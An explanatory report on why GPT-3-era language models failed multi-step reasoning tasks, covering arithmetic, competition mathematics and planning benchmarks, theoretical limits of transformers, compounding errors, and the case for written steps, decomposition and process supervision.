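# Reasoning failures of GPT-3-era language models and the case for smaller, checked steps

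## What were GPT-3-era models, and what counts as multi-step reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. GPT-3-era models are those that companies released between GPT-3, in mid-2020, and the end of 2022, shortly before GPT-4. They wrote fluent prose on almost any subject, yet they often failed problems whose answer depends on a chain of intermediate results, including arithmetic that schoolchildren manage. Researchers disagreed about the cause. To reduce the failures, they had the model write out its steps, split a problem into separate questions, or checked each step before relying on it. Some alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend) had wanted to split problems up before GPT-3 existed, because a person can oversee a small piece of work more easily than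 a large one, and the models' failures added a second reason to do so.

### How a language model produces text

The network does not work on letters or words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Gopher, a model from the company DeepMind, and set out the usual way to model the resulting sequence:

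P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. Training runs the network over a large amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This objective does not measure truth or valid arithmetic, so training favours correct sums only to the extent that the sums in the text are correct.

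A forward pass is one run of the network. It takes the tokens so far, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 96 layers. All 96 run once for each new token, whether that token is a comma or the answer to a long division, so the network can't use extra layers on a hard token and does more computation only when there are more tokens.

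After each forward pass, a program picks one token according to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. Temperature T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives "6" a probability of 50 percent, "8" 30 percent and "4" 20 percent. At temperature 1, the program picks "6" half the time. At 0.5, it picks "6" about 66 percent of the time, and near 0, almost always. *A Survey on GPT-3* (Zong and Krishnamachari, 2022) reports that in OpenAI's public interface, temperature 0 always gave the same output for the same input, and higher values, up to a maximum of 1, gave more varied outputs.

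Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a task by training it further on examples of that task, typically thousands or more, which changes its parameters. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user writes an input (the prompt) containing a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and the model continues the pattern. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no examples. For few-shot prompts, Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, because that was how many fitted into GPT-3's context window, the 2,048 tokens it could process at once. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

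The original GPT-3 did little besides continue text, so the wording of a prompt mattered a great deal. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested it on zero-shot questions that ended with the word "Answer". On most of the datasets tested, deleting that word sharply reduced the share of outputs that could be interpreted as an answer.

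### The models and their dates

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. According to the news article *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, the company then let selected applicants into a private test. They used the model through an API, an interface that sends text to a model on the company's servers and returns the continuation. OpenAI (2020) announced the API on June 11 as a general "text in, text out" service. The other large models most important to the study of reasoning came from DeepMind and Google.

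| Model | Developer | Date of paper | Parameters, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | 137 billion |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 540 billion |

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, built their model for conversation. They trained it to predict the next token on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text, then fine-tuned it on ratings from crowdworkers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested PaLM at all three of its sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters). Testing several sizes lets researchers see whether a failure becomes less common as the model grows.

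GPT-3 itself kept changing behind its name. OpenAI sold it in four sizes, ada, babbage, curie and davinci, of which davinci was the full model. Ye and colleagues trace what followed:

- text-davinci-001 was davinci after fine-tuning on demonstrations that people had written and on model outputs that raters had given top marks.
- code-davinci-002, released in 2022, had trained on ordinary text together with billions of lines of source code. It became the base of a new series, GPT-3.5.
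- text-davinci-002 was code-davinci-002 after the same kind of fine-tuning on demonstrations and top-rated outputs.
- text-davinci-003 added reinforcement learning, in which a second model, trained on human comparisons between outputs, scores what the first one writes.

OpenAI called models trained this way InstructGPT and made them the default on its API in January 2022 (OpenAI, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022).

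Model labels can mislead anyone who compares old scores. Wei and colleagues list text-davinci-002 under GPT-3 and write that it "presumably" corresponds to the InstructGPT model with 175 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues place the same model in the GPT-3.5 series and trace it back to a model trained on code. So a 2022 paper's result for "GPT-3" may come from a model trained quite differently from the one Brown and colleagues tested in 2020. The old experiments are also no longer straightforward to repeat, because OpenAI set January 4, 2024 as the date for withdrawing davinci, its smaller versions and all three text-davinci models.

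This report ends the GPT-3 era just before GPT-4's release in March 2023, partly for convenience. GPT-4 did much better on the school-level problems that had exposed the earlier models' weaknesses, and OpenAI did not disclose its size, so it could not be used in comparisons by parameter count. A sharper break came in 2024, when developers began training reasoning models to write long reasoning before they answer. In the GPT-3 era, whether a model wrote any steps often depended on the user's prompt.

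### Multi-step reasoning and the cookie problem

A task requires multi-step reasoning if its answer depends on intermediate results that the question does not supply. Naming a country's capital does not qualify, however obscure the country, and neither does a word problem solved by a single addition. The definition also covers tasks other than arithmetic. Wei and colleagues included a puzzle in which a coin starts heads up, one person flips it, another does not, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. The effect of each person's action depends on how the previous person left the coin.

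The best-known test of this kind from the period is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Human writers composed the problems. Each one takes between two and eight steps, nearly all of them elementary arithmetic, and the paper's own standard of difficulty is that a bright middle school student should be able to solve every one. In one of them Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share the cookies equally. How many does each person eat? The reference solution has three lines:

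- 4 × 2 = 8 dozen
- 8 × 12 = 96 cookies
- 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each

The problem doesn't state that a dozen is 12, so the solver has to know it already. Someone could also write the whole solution as 4 × 2 × 12 / 16 and call it one step. The number of steps depends on how the solution is written as well as on the problem, so claims about how accuracy changes with the number of steps rely on a convention for counting them.

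Now suppose the solver misreads the first line and adds instead of multiplying, getting 4 + 2 = 6 dozen. The next two calculations, 6 × 12 = 72 and 72 / 16 = 4.5, are correct, but the answer is still wrong because each calculation takes its input from the one before. A person might notice the half cookie and go back. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a model which writes one token after another has no mechanism for correcting its own errors, so a solution that goes wrong soon becomes impossible to correct. That may be slightly overstated, since the sampling procedure allows a model to write "that cannot be right" next. But the wrong "6 dozen" stays in the text, and every later token depends on it.

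### Ways to put the problem to a model

In direct answering, the model gives only the final number. The prompt ends after the question, so the model has to produce "6" as the next token. Any multiplying and dividing must happen inside one forward pass, and the model never writes out the 8 or the 96.

With written steps, the model produces the three lines before the answer. That takes perhaps thirty tokens, hence thirty forward passes, and once the 96 is in the text, the model can read it back as input. Such steps are commonly called a scratchpad or a chain of thought. A scratchpad is text in which a model writes intermediate results, originally in a format learned from worked examples. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits the term to Nye and colleagues, who tried the method with fine-tuning and with few-shot prompts, mainly on computer programs. A chain of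 thought is intermediate reasoning in ordinary language. Wei and colleagues elicited it by changing only the solved examples in the prompt, adding the reasoning between each question and its answer.

Decomposition replaces the problem with smaller ones and combines their answers. Here, each smaller problem goes to the model in a separate call, which is a fresh request with its own input. One call asks how many dozen there are in 4 batches of 2 dozen, another asks how many cookies make 8 dozen, and the last asks for 96 divided by 16. The input for the division doesn't need to mention Beth or cookies. Factored cognition isolates tasks in this way deliberately. The tasks are small and mostly independent, and each worker, human or machine, sees little of the whole problem. Someone or something still has to choose the questions and pass the results between calls. An early error can also spread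 from one call to the next. If the first call returns 6, the last will divide 72 by 16 and return 4.5.

Stopping the slip requires a verifier, which is a person, model or program that judges whether a step or a whole solution is correct. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator, which evaluated expressions such as 4 × 2 and replaced the model's own result with the right one. This removes slips in multiplication, but it would not help the solver who added instead of multiplying, because 4 + 2 really is 6. Only a verifier that compares the step with the story about Beth can tell that the operation was wrong. Cobbe and colleagues also trained a language model to estimate the probability that a whole solution is correct.

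### Outcome and process supervision

A verifier of that sort has to learn from labels, as does the model that writes the solutions if developers want to improve it by training. Outcome supervision trains or selects a system by whether its final result is right, while process supervision uses whether each reasoning step is right. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, applied both to GSM8K. Their outcome scheme labels every step "correct" if the full attempt ended in the right answer, and "incorrect" otherwise. For the process scheme, human annotators looked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something false or would have to be undone to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake count as correct, and the mistake and everything after it count as incorrect.

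Applied to four attempts at the cookie problem, the schemes give these labels:

| Attempt | Outcome labels | Process labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 / 16 = 6 | correct, correct, correct | correct, correct, correct |
| 4 + 2 = 6 dozen; 6 × 12 = 72; 72 / 16 = 4.5 | incorrect, incorrect, incorrect | incorrect, incorrect, incorrect |
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 / 16 = 8 | incorrect, incorrect, incorrect | correct, correct, incorrect |
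| 4 + 2 = 6, so each person eats 6 | correct | incorrect |

When only the final division is wrong, process labels mark that step as the error, while outcome labels mark the two correct steps as wrong too. The attempt that adds 4 and 2 and stops is more troubling, because its reasoning is nonsense but its answer happens to be right, so outcome supervision would reward it. Cobbe and colleagues, who labelled their training solutions by final answer alone, acknowledged that some flawed solutions would be labelled correct this way.

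Uesato and colleagues measure the two kinds of failure separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems with at least one wrong written step. Final-answer error is easy to measure because every GSM8K answer is an integer, so a program can check it, but people have to read the steps to measure trace error.

A reader who approves every line has judged only the text. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written steps reflect what produced the answer. A model could in principle write three correct lines about Beth's cookies but reach its answer of 6 in a different way. Wei and colleagues described a chain of thought as a window on how the model might have reached its answer, but they left open the question of what computation produced that answer.

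## Which reasoning tasks did these models fail?

OpenAI's researchers recorded many of GPT-3's failures themselves, in the paper that introduced the model. Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests, each with 2,000 randomly generated problems in words, such as "What is 48 plus 76?" All ten used direct answering, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. With solved examples in the prompt, the full model got these results:

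| Task | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 48 + 76 | 100% |
| 2-digit subtraction | 34 − 53 | 98.9% |
| 3-digit addition | 512 + 346 | 80.2% |
| 3-digit subtraction | 512 − 346 | 94.2% |
| 4-digit addition and subtraction | 4,127 + 2,518 | 25–26% |
| 5-digit addition and subtraction | 41,270 − 25,183 | 9–10% |
| 2-digit multiplication | 24 × 42 | 29.2% |
| Two operations on three 1-digit numbers | 6 + (4 × 8) | 21.3% |

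GPT-3's accuracy fell from 80 percent on three-digit addition to about 25 percent on four-digit addition. A child who can do the first can usually do the second, because the procedure is the same with one more column. GPT-3 also did better at three-digit subtraction than at three-digit addition, which is odd, and Brown and colleagues don't explain it.

The test with three numbers is the one of the ten that most resembles the cookie problem. To solve 6 + (4 × 8), you first have to multiply 4 by 8. GPT-3 got about one in five of these problems right, although every number in them has a single digit. None of the tests covers one-digit multiplication alone, so it's hard to say how many of the errors came from combining two operations.

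Smaller versions of GPT-3 did much worse at arithmetic. The second-largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems about half the time and scored below 10 percent on every other arithmetic task.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised sums. They searched its training data for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They searched for only two ways of writing a sum, so they may have missed some. But there are a million possible three-digit additions, and the wrong answers often looked like failures to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was trying to calculate.

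### Letters and pairs of sentences

The same paper has five tests in which the model must recover a distorted word, each with 10,000 examples. GPT-3 removed stray punctuation from between the letters about 67 percent of the time. It solved about 40 percent of anagrams that left the first two and last two letters in place, and 15 percent of those that kept only the first and last in place. When the word was spelled backwards ("stcejbo" for "objects"), it scored 0.44 percent, even with 100 solved examples in the prompt, and no smaller version could do the task either.

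GPT-3 receives tokens rather than letters, which explains part of the difficulty but not all of it, since it also received the anagrams as tokens.

GPT-3 was also weak at comparing two pieces of text. In the Word in Context (WiC) test, the model reads two sentences and decides whether a word has the same meaning in both. GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, while guessing would score 50. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the prompt, and none helped much. BERT-Large, a far smaller fine-tuned model, scored 69.6 percent.

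ANLI, or Adversarial Natural Language Inference, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its creators chose questions that earlier models got wrong. All the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 33 percent, which is chance. On the third and last round of questions, the full model closed almost half the gap between chance and the best result then known.

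WiC hardly tests multi-step reasoning, but GPT-3's performance on it shows how uneven the model was. It scored 65.2 percent on analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, compared with 57 percent for the average applicant.

### Copying, reversing and adding long strings

In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for the simplest operation that still causes errors. They tested text-davinci-002, which they call GPT-3, and started with copying. The prompt contained four solved examples, each with four or five digits separated by spaces, and the model then had to copy a longer number.

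GPT-3 copied random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly, but it became unreliable beyond about 30 digits when the number was a single repeated digit, as in 2 2 2 2 2. T5, a small Google model that Qian and colleagues fine-tuned on numbers of up to five digits, copied only 78 percent of five-digit repeated numbers correctly. In one longer number, it turned 6 0 6 0 6 5 into 6 0 6 5. Qian and colleagues suspect that these models track their position by matching the last few digits, which stops working when the digits all look alike.

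The reversal task used lists of common nouns instead of letters. Each noun was a single token, which removed the difficulty GPT-3 had with "stcejbo". Text-davinci-002 could reverse short lists, but its accuracy dropped on lists of more than about 20 items.

Addition was harder again, and here Qian and colleagues tried several remedies on sums of up to 30 digits:

- Writing out the column-by-column working raised accuracy, and finer steps helped more than coarse ones.
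- Adding a label to each digit (A, B, C and so on), so that two identical digits no longer looked the same, raised it further.
- Letting the model call small programs for operations such as adding two digits helped a good deal with long numbers. Accuracy still declined with length, because the model had to choose which digits to pass to the program and sometimes chose wrongly.

Only one method, called a "tutor", gave perfect scores at every length tested. Instead of writing the answer, the model writes a series of small actions, such as moving a cursor one place, checking for the end of the number and adding the digits under the cursor. The model learned this from fifteen examples of up to five digits. The result is impressive, but the model does very little of the addition, because a program adds the digits and keeps the carry while the model repeats a short loop until the number ends.

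### Competition mathematics

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced a much harder test in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. MATH has 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, and covers seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one of the easier problems, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the model must work out how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, because he can choose two yellows or any of six pairs of different colours. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, allowing for differences in format such as 0.5 and 1/2.

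GPT-3 scored 5.2 percent on MATH with eight example problems in its prompt. The examples included only final answers because full solutions would not fit. The best score in the paper was 6.9 percent, from a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues had trained it on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises and then fine-tuned it on MATH. It solved about 15 percent of the easiest problems and 4 percent of the hardest.

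For comparison, six university students each tried 20 of the problems, with an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Six people are too few for a reliable human baseline, but the gap between their scores and the models' is so wide that this hardly matters.

Some of the other results in the paper are more surprising than the low scores:

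- When the best GPT-2 model wrote out a solution before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9 to 5.3 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues guessed that early mistakes derailed the text that followed. Experiments with much larger models later went the other way.
- A smaller GPT-2 model received the entire correct solution apart from the final answer, and it still got only about 40 percent right. In some of these problems, the last step takes real work, but in many the answer is nearly on the page.
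- The best model was often close to 100 percent confident when it was wrong, so a user could not have relied on its confidence to catch the errors.

#### The limits of size

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 percent on MATH. GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10¹¹. The GPT-2 scores are enough to reproduce the estimate. Accuracy rose from 5.4 percent at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9 percent at 1.5 billion, a gain of 1.5 points for a 15-fold increase, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. Reaching 40 percent would take another 33 points, or about 26 more tenfold increases, and 1.5 billion times 10²⁶ is roughly 10³⁵.

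This extrapolates very far from a very small rise, but other evidence supported the same conclusion. Rae and colleagues found that scaling models up to the full-size Gopher helped less with mathematics and logic than with tasks such as reading comprehension. It was reasonable in 2021 to think that size alone would not solve MATH, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the field would need new algorithms.

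#### How forecasters misjudged MATH

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts of AI progress on it and three other benchmarks. According to his later review, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, forecasters predicted the best score any system would have reached by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. For MATH, they expected 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. Steinhardt had expected slower progress and found these forecasts startlingly high.

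The forecasts were far too low. By the first deadline, in June 2022, Google's Minerva had scored just over 50 percent on MATH, a result the forecasters had expected in 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, described progress as much faster than predicted. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the first-year results for MATH and for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, both fell far outside the forecasters' range, but the second-year MATH result fell within it.

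Hendrycks and colleagues assumed in their estimate that developers would keep enlarging the same kind of model, trained in the same way, so this result doesn't quite prove them wrong about size. Minerva was a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on scientific and mathematical text, and it wrote out its working. It had 540 billion parameters, far fewer than the 10³⁵ in their estimate. The forecasters have less of an excuse, because the contest allowed any method.

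The best score on the MATH dataset kept rising. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), closed on January 1, 2025 with a result of 94.8 percent. Models may have memorized some of the answers, since the problems come from public competitions and many were online, but memorization seems unlikely to explain most of the score.

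A model could hardly get 19 in 20 competition problems right if it often failed to add four-digit numbers, so that failure had largely gone by 2025, at least for models that write out their working. The MATH score is weaker evidence about direct answering, or about 30-digit sums and long runs of repeated digits, which competition problems rarely involve. A model that can run code doesn't need to do those itself. MATH also doesn't test the comparisons in WiC and ANLI, and it is unclear how current models would score on those under GPT-3's conditions.

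### Planning

In a planning problem, every action changes what the solver can do next. In *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) argued that existing tests, including GSM8K's school word problems, were too shallow to support claims about the models' reasoning. They instead used Blocksworld, a standard problem in planning research.

Blocksworld has coloured blocks, a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a yellow block is on a red one, and the goal is to have red on blue. The plan is to lift yellow, put it on the table, pick up red and stack it on blue. Without the second action, the third is illegal because the hand is still full.

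The prompt contains the rules in English, at least one solved example and a new problem. A program translates the model's answer back into formal actions and checks whether they are legal and reach the goal. One illegal action makes the whole plan wrong.

The first version of the study tested the original GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. A companion paper, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), put the share of correct plans at about 3 percent. The 2023 revision of the first study, under the new title *PlanBench*, compared text-davinci-002 with GPT-4 on a larger set of tasks. These are some of the results:

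| Task | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a plan that reaches the goal | 6.8% | 34.3% |
| Judge a plan and explain any fault | 12% | 58.6% |
| Predict the result of a list of legal actions | 0.6% | 31.8% |
| Write a new plan after an unexpected change | 6.6% | 48.1% |
| Solve the example problem again, with its goals in a different order | 77.8% | 76.8% |

Predicting the result of a list of actions only requires the model to follow what happens to the blocks, without any planning. In this task, text-davinci-002 was right in 4 cases out of 600, though the scoring was strict because the whole final arrangement had to be correct. This result is the clearest sign in the study that the model had trouble keeping track of intermediate results. Its one good score was on a task where it could copy the plan from the prompt.

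Valmeekam and colleagues also made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, with the same rules but misleading names for the actions and objects. The renaming makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, but it sharply lowered language models' scores. *LLMs Still Can’t Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) compared newer models on 600 problems of each kind. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of the ordinary problems but only 26 of the renamed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had the best score on ordinary Blocksworld, 62.6 percent with no example, but scored 0.8 percent on the renamed version under the same conditions. No model in that comparison reached 5 percent on the renamed version.

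The large improvement between 2022 and 2024 seems to have depended heavily on familiar words, and could reflect knowledge about stacking blocks more than a general ability to plan. Misleading names may make a problem harder for people too, but a person with time and paper would probably not fall from 63 percent to 1 percent.

Reasoning models did better, though it's less clear by how much. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was effective on these problems, but the same paper found that its accuracy tended to decline as plans grew longer, and concluded that the gains were neither general nor robust. o1-preview was an early reasoning model. Developers have released several generations since, and the decline may now be smaller or begin at much longer plans.

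### The 2026 survey

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys studies of this kind. It distinguishes models that plainly do badly on a task from models whose scores look adequate until someone changes the question slightly. Text-davinci-002's result of 4 out of 600 is the first kind of failure, while Llama's drop on the renamed blocks fits the second better.

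They report a similar change in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In a typical test, someone has a false belief about what a box contains, and the model must predict what that person will expect to find. GPT-3 largely failed such tests. GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, can solve many standard tests, but small changes to the wording still cause errors.

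The survey was published in February 2026, but much of its evidence is older, so it isn't a reliable description of models in 2026. For example, Song and colleagues write that even advanced models struggle to infer a rule from a few examples, citing four studies from 2023 to 2025. Papers also take months to appear, so the models in them are often older still. The survey is more useful as a list of failures to test for again, preferably with the wording changed.

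## Why did accuracy fall as problems needed more steps?

At least four explanations could account for why GPT-3-era models failed at longer problems. A model that answers directly can use only a fixed amount of computation. Even a small error rate per step adds up over many steps. A model may rely on numbers and phrases it saw often in training instead of a general method. And a model that can do each step separately may still choose the wrong steps or fail to combine them. These explanations could all be true, and researchers have since tested several of them on much newer models.

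### A fixed amount of computation

GPT-3, like nearly all large language models, is a transformer, which processes each token through a series of layers. A layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another usually has to wait for a later layer. GPT-3's 96 layers therefore limit how many calculations it can do in a row before producing a token. If a problem needs a longer chain, the model can answer directly only by using a shortcut or guessing.

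*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) makes this precise. It starts from earlier proofs that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of simple logic gates can solve these problems at a fixed depth, meaning that the longest path from input to output does not grow with the input. The circuit can get wider as the input grows, and some of its gates can take a majority vote, which lets the circuit count.

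Such a circuit can solve the coin puzzle from Wei and colleagues by counting the flips, even though each flip acts on the result of the one before. If the number of flips is even, the coin ends up the way it started. But if the problem is a long list of swaps among five different cups in a row, nobody knows how to find the final order with a circuit of fixed depth, and most complexity theorists believe it can't be done.

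The exact boundary depends on which simplified model of the network one uses. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a proof by Hahn (2020) that transformers with "hard" attention, which picks out single tokens instead of averaging over many, can't determine whether a count is odd or even. Those transformers would fail the coin puzzle too.

#### What written steps add

With the cups, a model that can write simply notes the new order after each swap. Each line then takes one swap applied to the line before, which is easy. Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of writing, for an input of n tokens:

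| Written tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as the cups |
| About n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

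For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10 and n² is a million. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which as few as log n steps would help, and they note that very long chains of polynomial length are likely impractical with a large model.

In the main proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, so a calculation of t steps takes about t tokens. To take the next step, the transformer needs the symbol the machine last wrote at its current place on the tape, and it uses attention to find the earlier token that recorded that symbol.

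This construction assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network, but similar results hold under other assumptions. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises work by Li and colleagues showing that, even with limited numerical precision, written steps let a transformer with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problem grew. The limit on direct answers still holds. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought tend to put them inside TC⁰.

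The theorem doesn't explain why GPT-3 couldn't add four-digit numbers. Adding or multiplying two whole numbers is a problem in TC⁰, so the theorem gives no reason to expect failure there. It also describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and four-digit numbers are short. Finally, it concerns what a network could do with ideal parameters, while GPT-3 had only the parameters that training found.

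#### A two-layer network that learned to multiply

The difference between what a network could compute and what it learns turns out to be large. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. To get one digit of a product, you add up all the products of digits that belong in that column, add the carry from the column before, and keep the last digit. For 12 × 34:

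- The units column is 2 × 4 = 8.
- The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so you write 0 and carry 1.
- The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carry, which is 4. The answer is 408.

In longer multiplications, the middle columns combine the most products. A two-layer transformer trained only on questions and answers solved less than 1 percent of four-digit problems. It learned the digits at the two ends of the answer but never the four in the middle. A 12-layer version failed in the same way.

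Bai and colleagues then trained another two-layer model on examples with the working written out, removing a little more of it in each round until only the question and answer were left. The model got 100 percent right without writing any working, so two layers were enough, and ordinary training had failed to find the right parameters.

The successful model's first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier tokens. Its second layer collects the results each column needs. Bai and colleagues also got a model to learn the task without written working in its training data, by adding a training signal that made it track the running total.

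These are tiny, specialised models, so they don't show what GPT-3 was doing. They also write the eight digits of the answer one at a time, starting with the units, which gives them eight forward passes instead of one. Larger models can do better with ordinary training. Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters whose accuracy levelled off at 95 percent.

Bai and colleagues think multiplication is hard to learn because the model has to connect digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the digits are far apart only because we write numbers in a line. On a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do it. But that network works by repeating a small local operation, which a transformer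 can do only a limited number of times in a single forward pass.

#### One-pass answers in 2026

Newer models have the same weakness when they can't write out their reasoning. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tests Jev, a model that answers in one forward pass, alongside open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. It selects the questions using Qwen3.8-27B, a model that does reason in writing. On the questions that needed reasoning, the 27-billion-parameter models got 62 to 70 percent right in one pass, and the smaller models got 53 to 60 percent. Every model scored 21 to 38 percentage points higher on the questions it should have been able to solve in one pass.

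The paper also compares one-pass models built on ordinary language models with one-pass models built on models trained to reason. At 4 billion parameters, both had an overall accuracy of about 87 percent. On one group of questions about the final state of something, the one built on a reasoning model scored 50 percent, while the other scored 70 percent. This is good evidence for the fixed-computation explanation, because it suggests that a reasoning model's advantage comes from the tokens it writes and not from a better single pass.

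*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* describes a similar result from the GPT-3 era. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to answer GSM8K problems without steps, and it scored 5.2 percent, compared with 20.6 percent with steps.

### Errors that compound

Writing out the steps gives a model more computation, but each step is also another chance to make a mistake. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, it solves an n-step problem with probability pⁿ. At 90 percent accuracy per step, it solves about 59 percent of five-step problems (0.9⁵). At 99 percent, it solves about 95 percent (0.99⁵).

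Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length H at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The last column of this table uses s = 50 percent and rounds up to a whole step:

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length at which success drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
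| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it would make the model about as reliable on problems ten times as long.

#### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that mistakes are independent and that the model never recovers from one, and these assumptions may not hold. If a model misunderstands one problem in ten and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other nine, its accuracy is 90 percent per step and also 90 percent on five-step problems, where the formula gives 59 percent. A model that corrects some of its mistakes will also score higher than the formula predicts.

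GPT-3's addition scores, by contrast, fell faster than a constant error rate per step would predict. If each column of a sum counts as a step, GPT-3's 80 percent accuracy on three-digit addition works out to about 93 percent per column. At that rate, it should have solved 74 percent of four-digit sums, but it solved about 25 percent, or 71 percent per column. This is a rough test, because GPT-3 may not have added column by column, but it suggests that longer sums made each part of the calculation less reliable as well as adding more parts.

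#### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested this kind of failure with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The procedure is the same every turn, so any failure comes from carrying it out incorrectly.

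All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models completed more turns without an error than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could usually do a single step just as well. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for.

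To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was partly responsible. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They hypothesize that because the model is trained to predict likely text, a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. Making models larger didn't reduce this effect.

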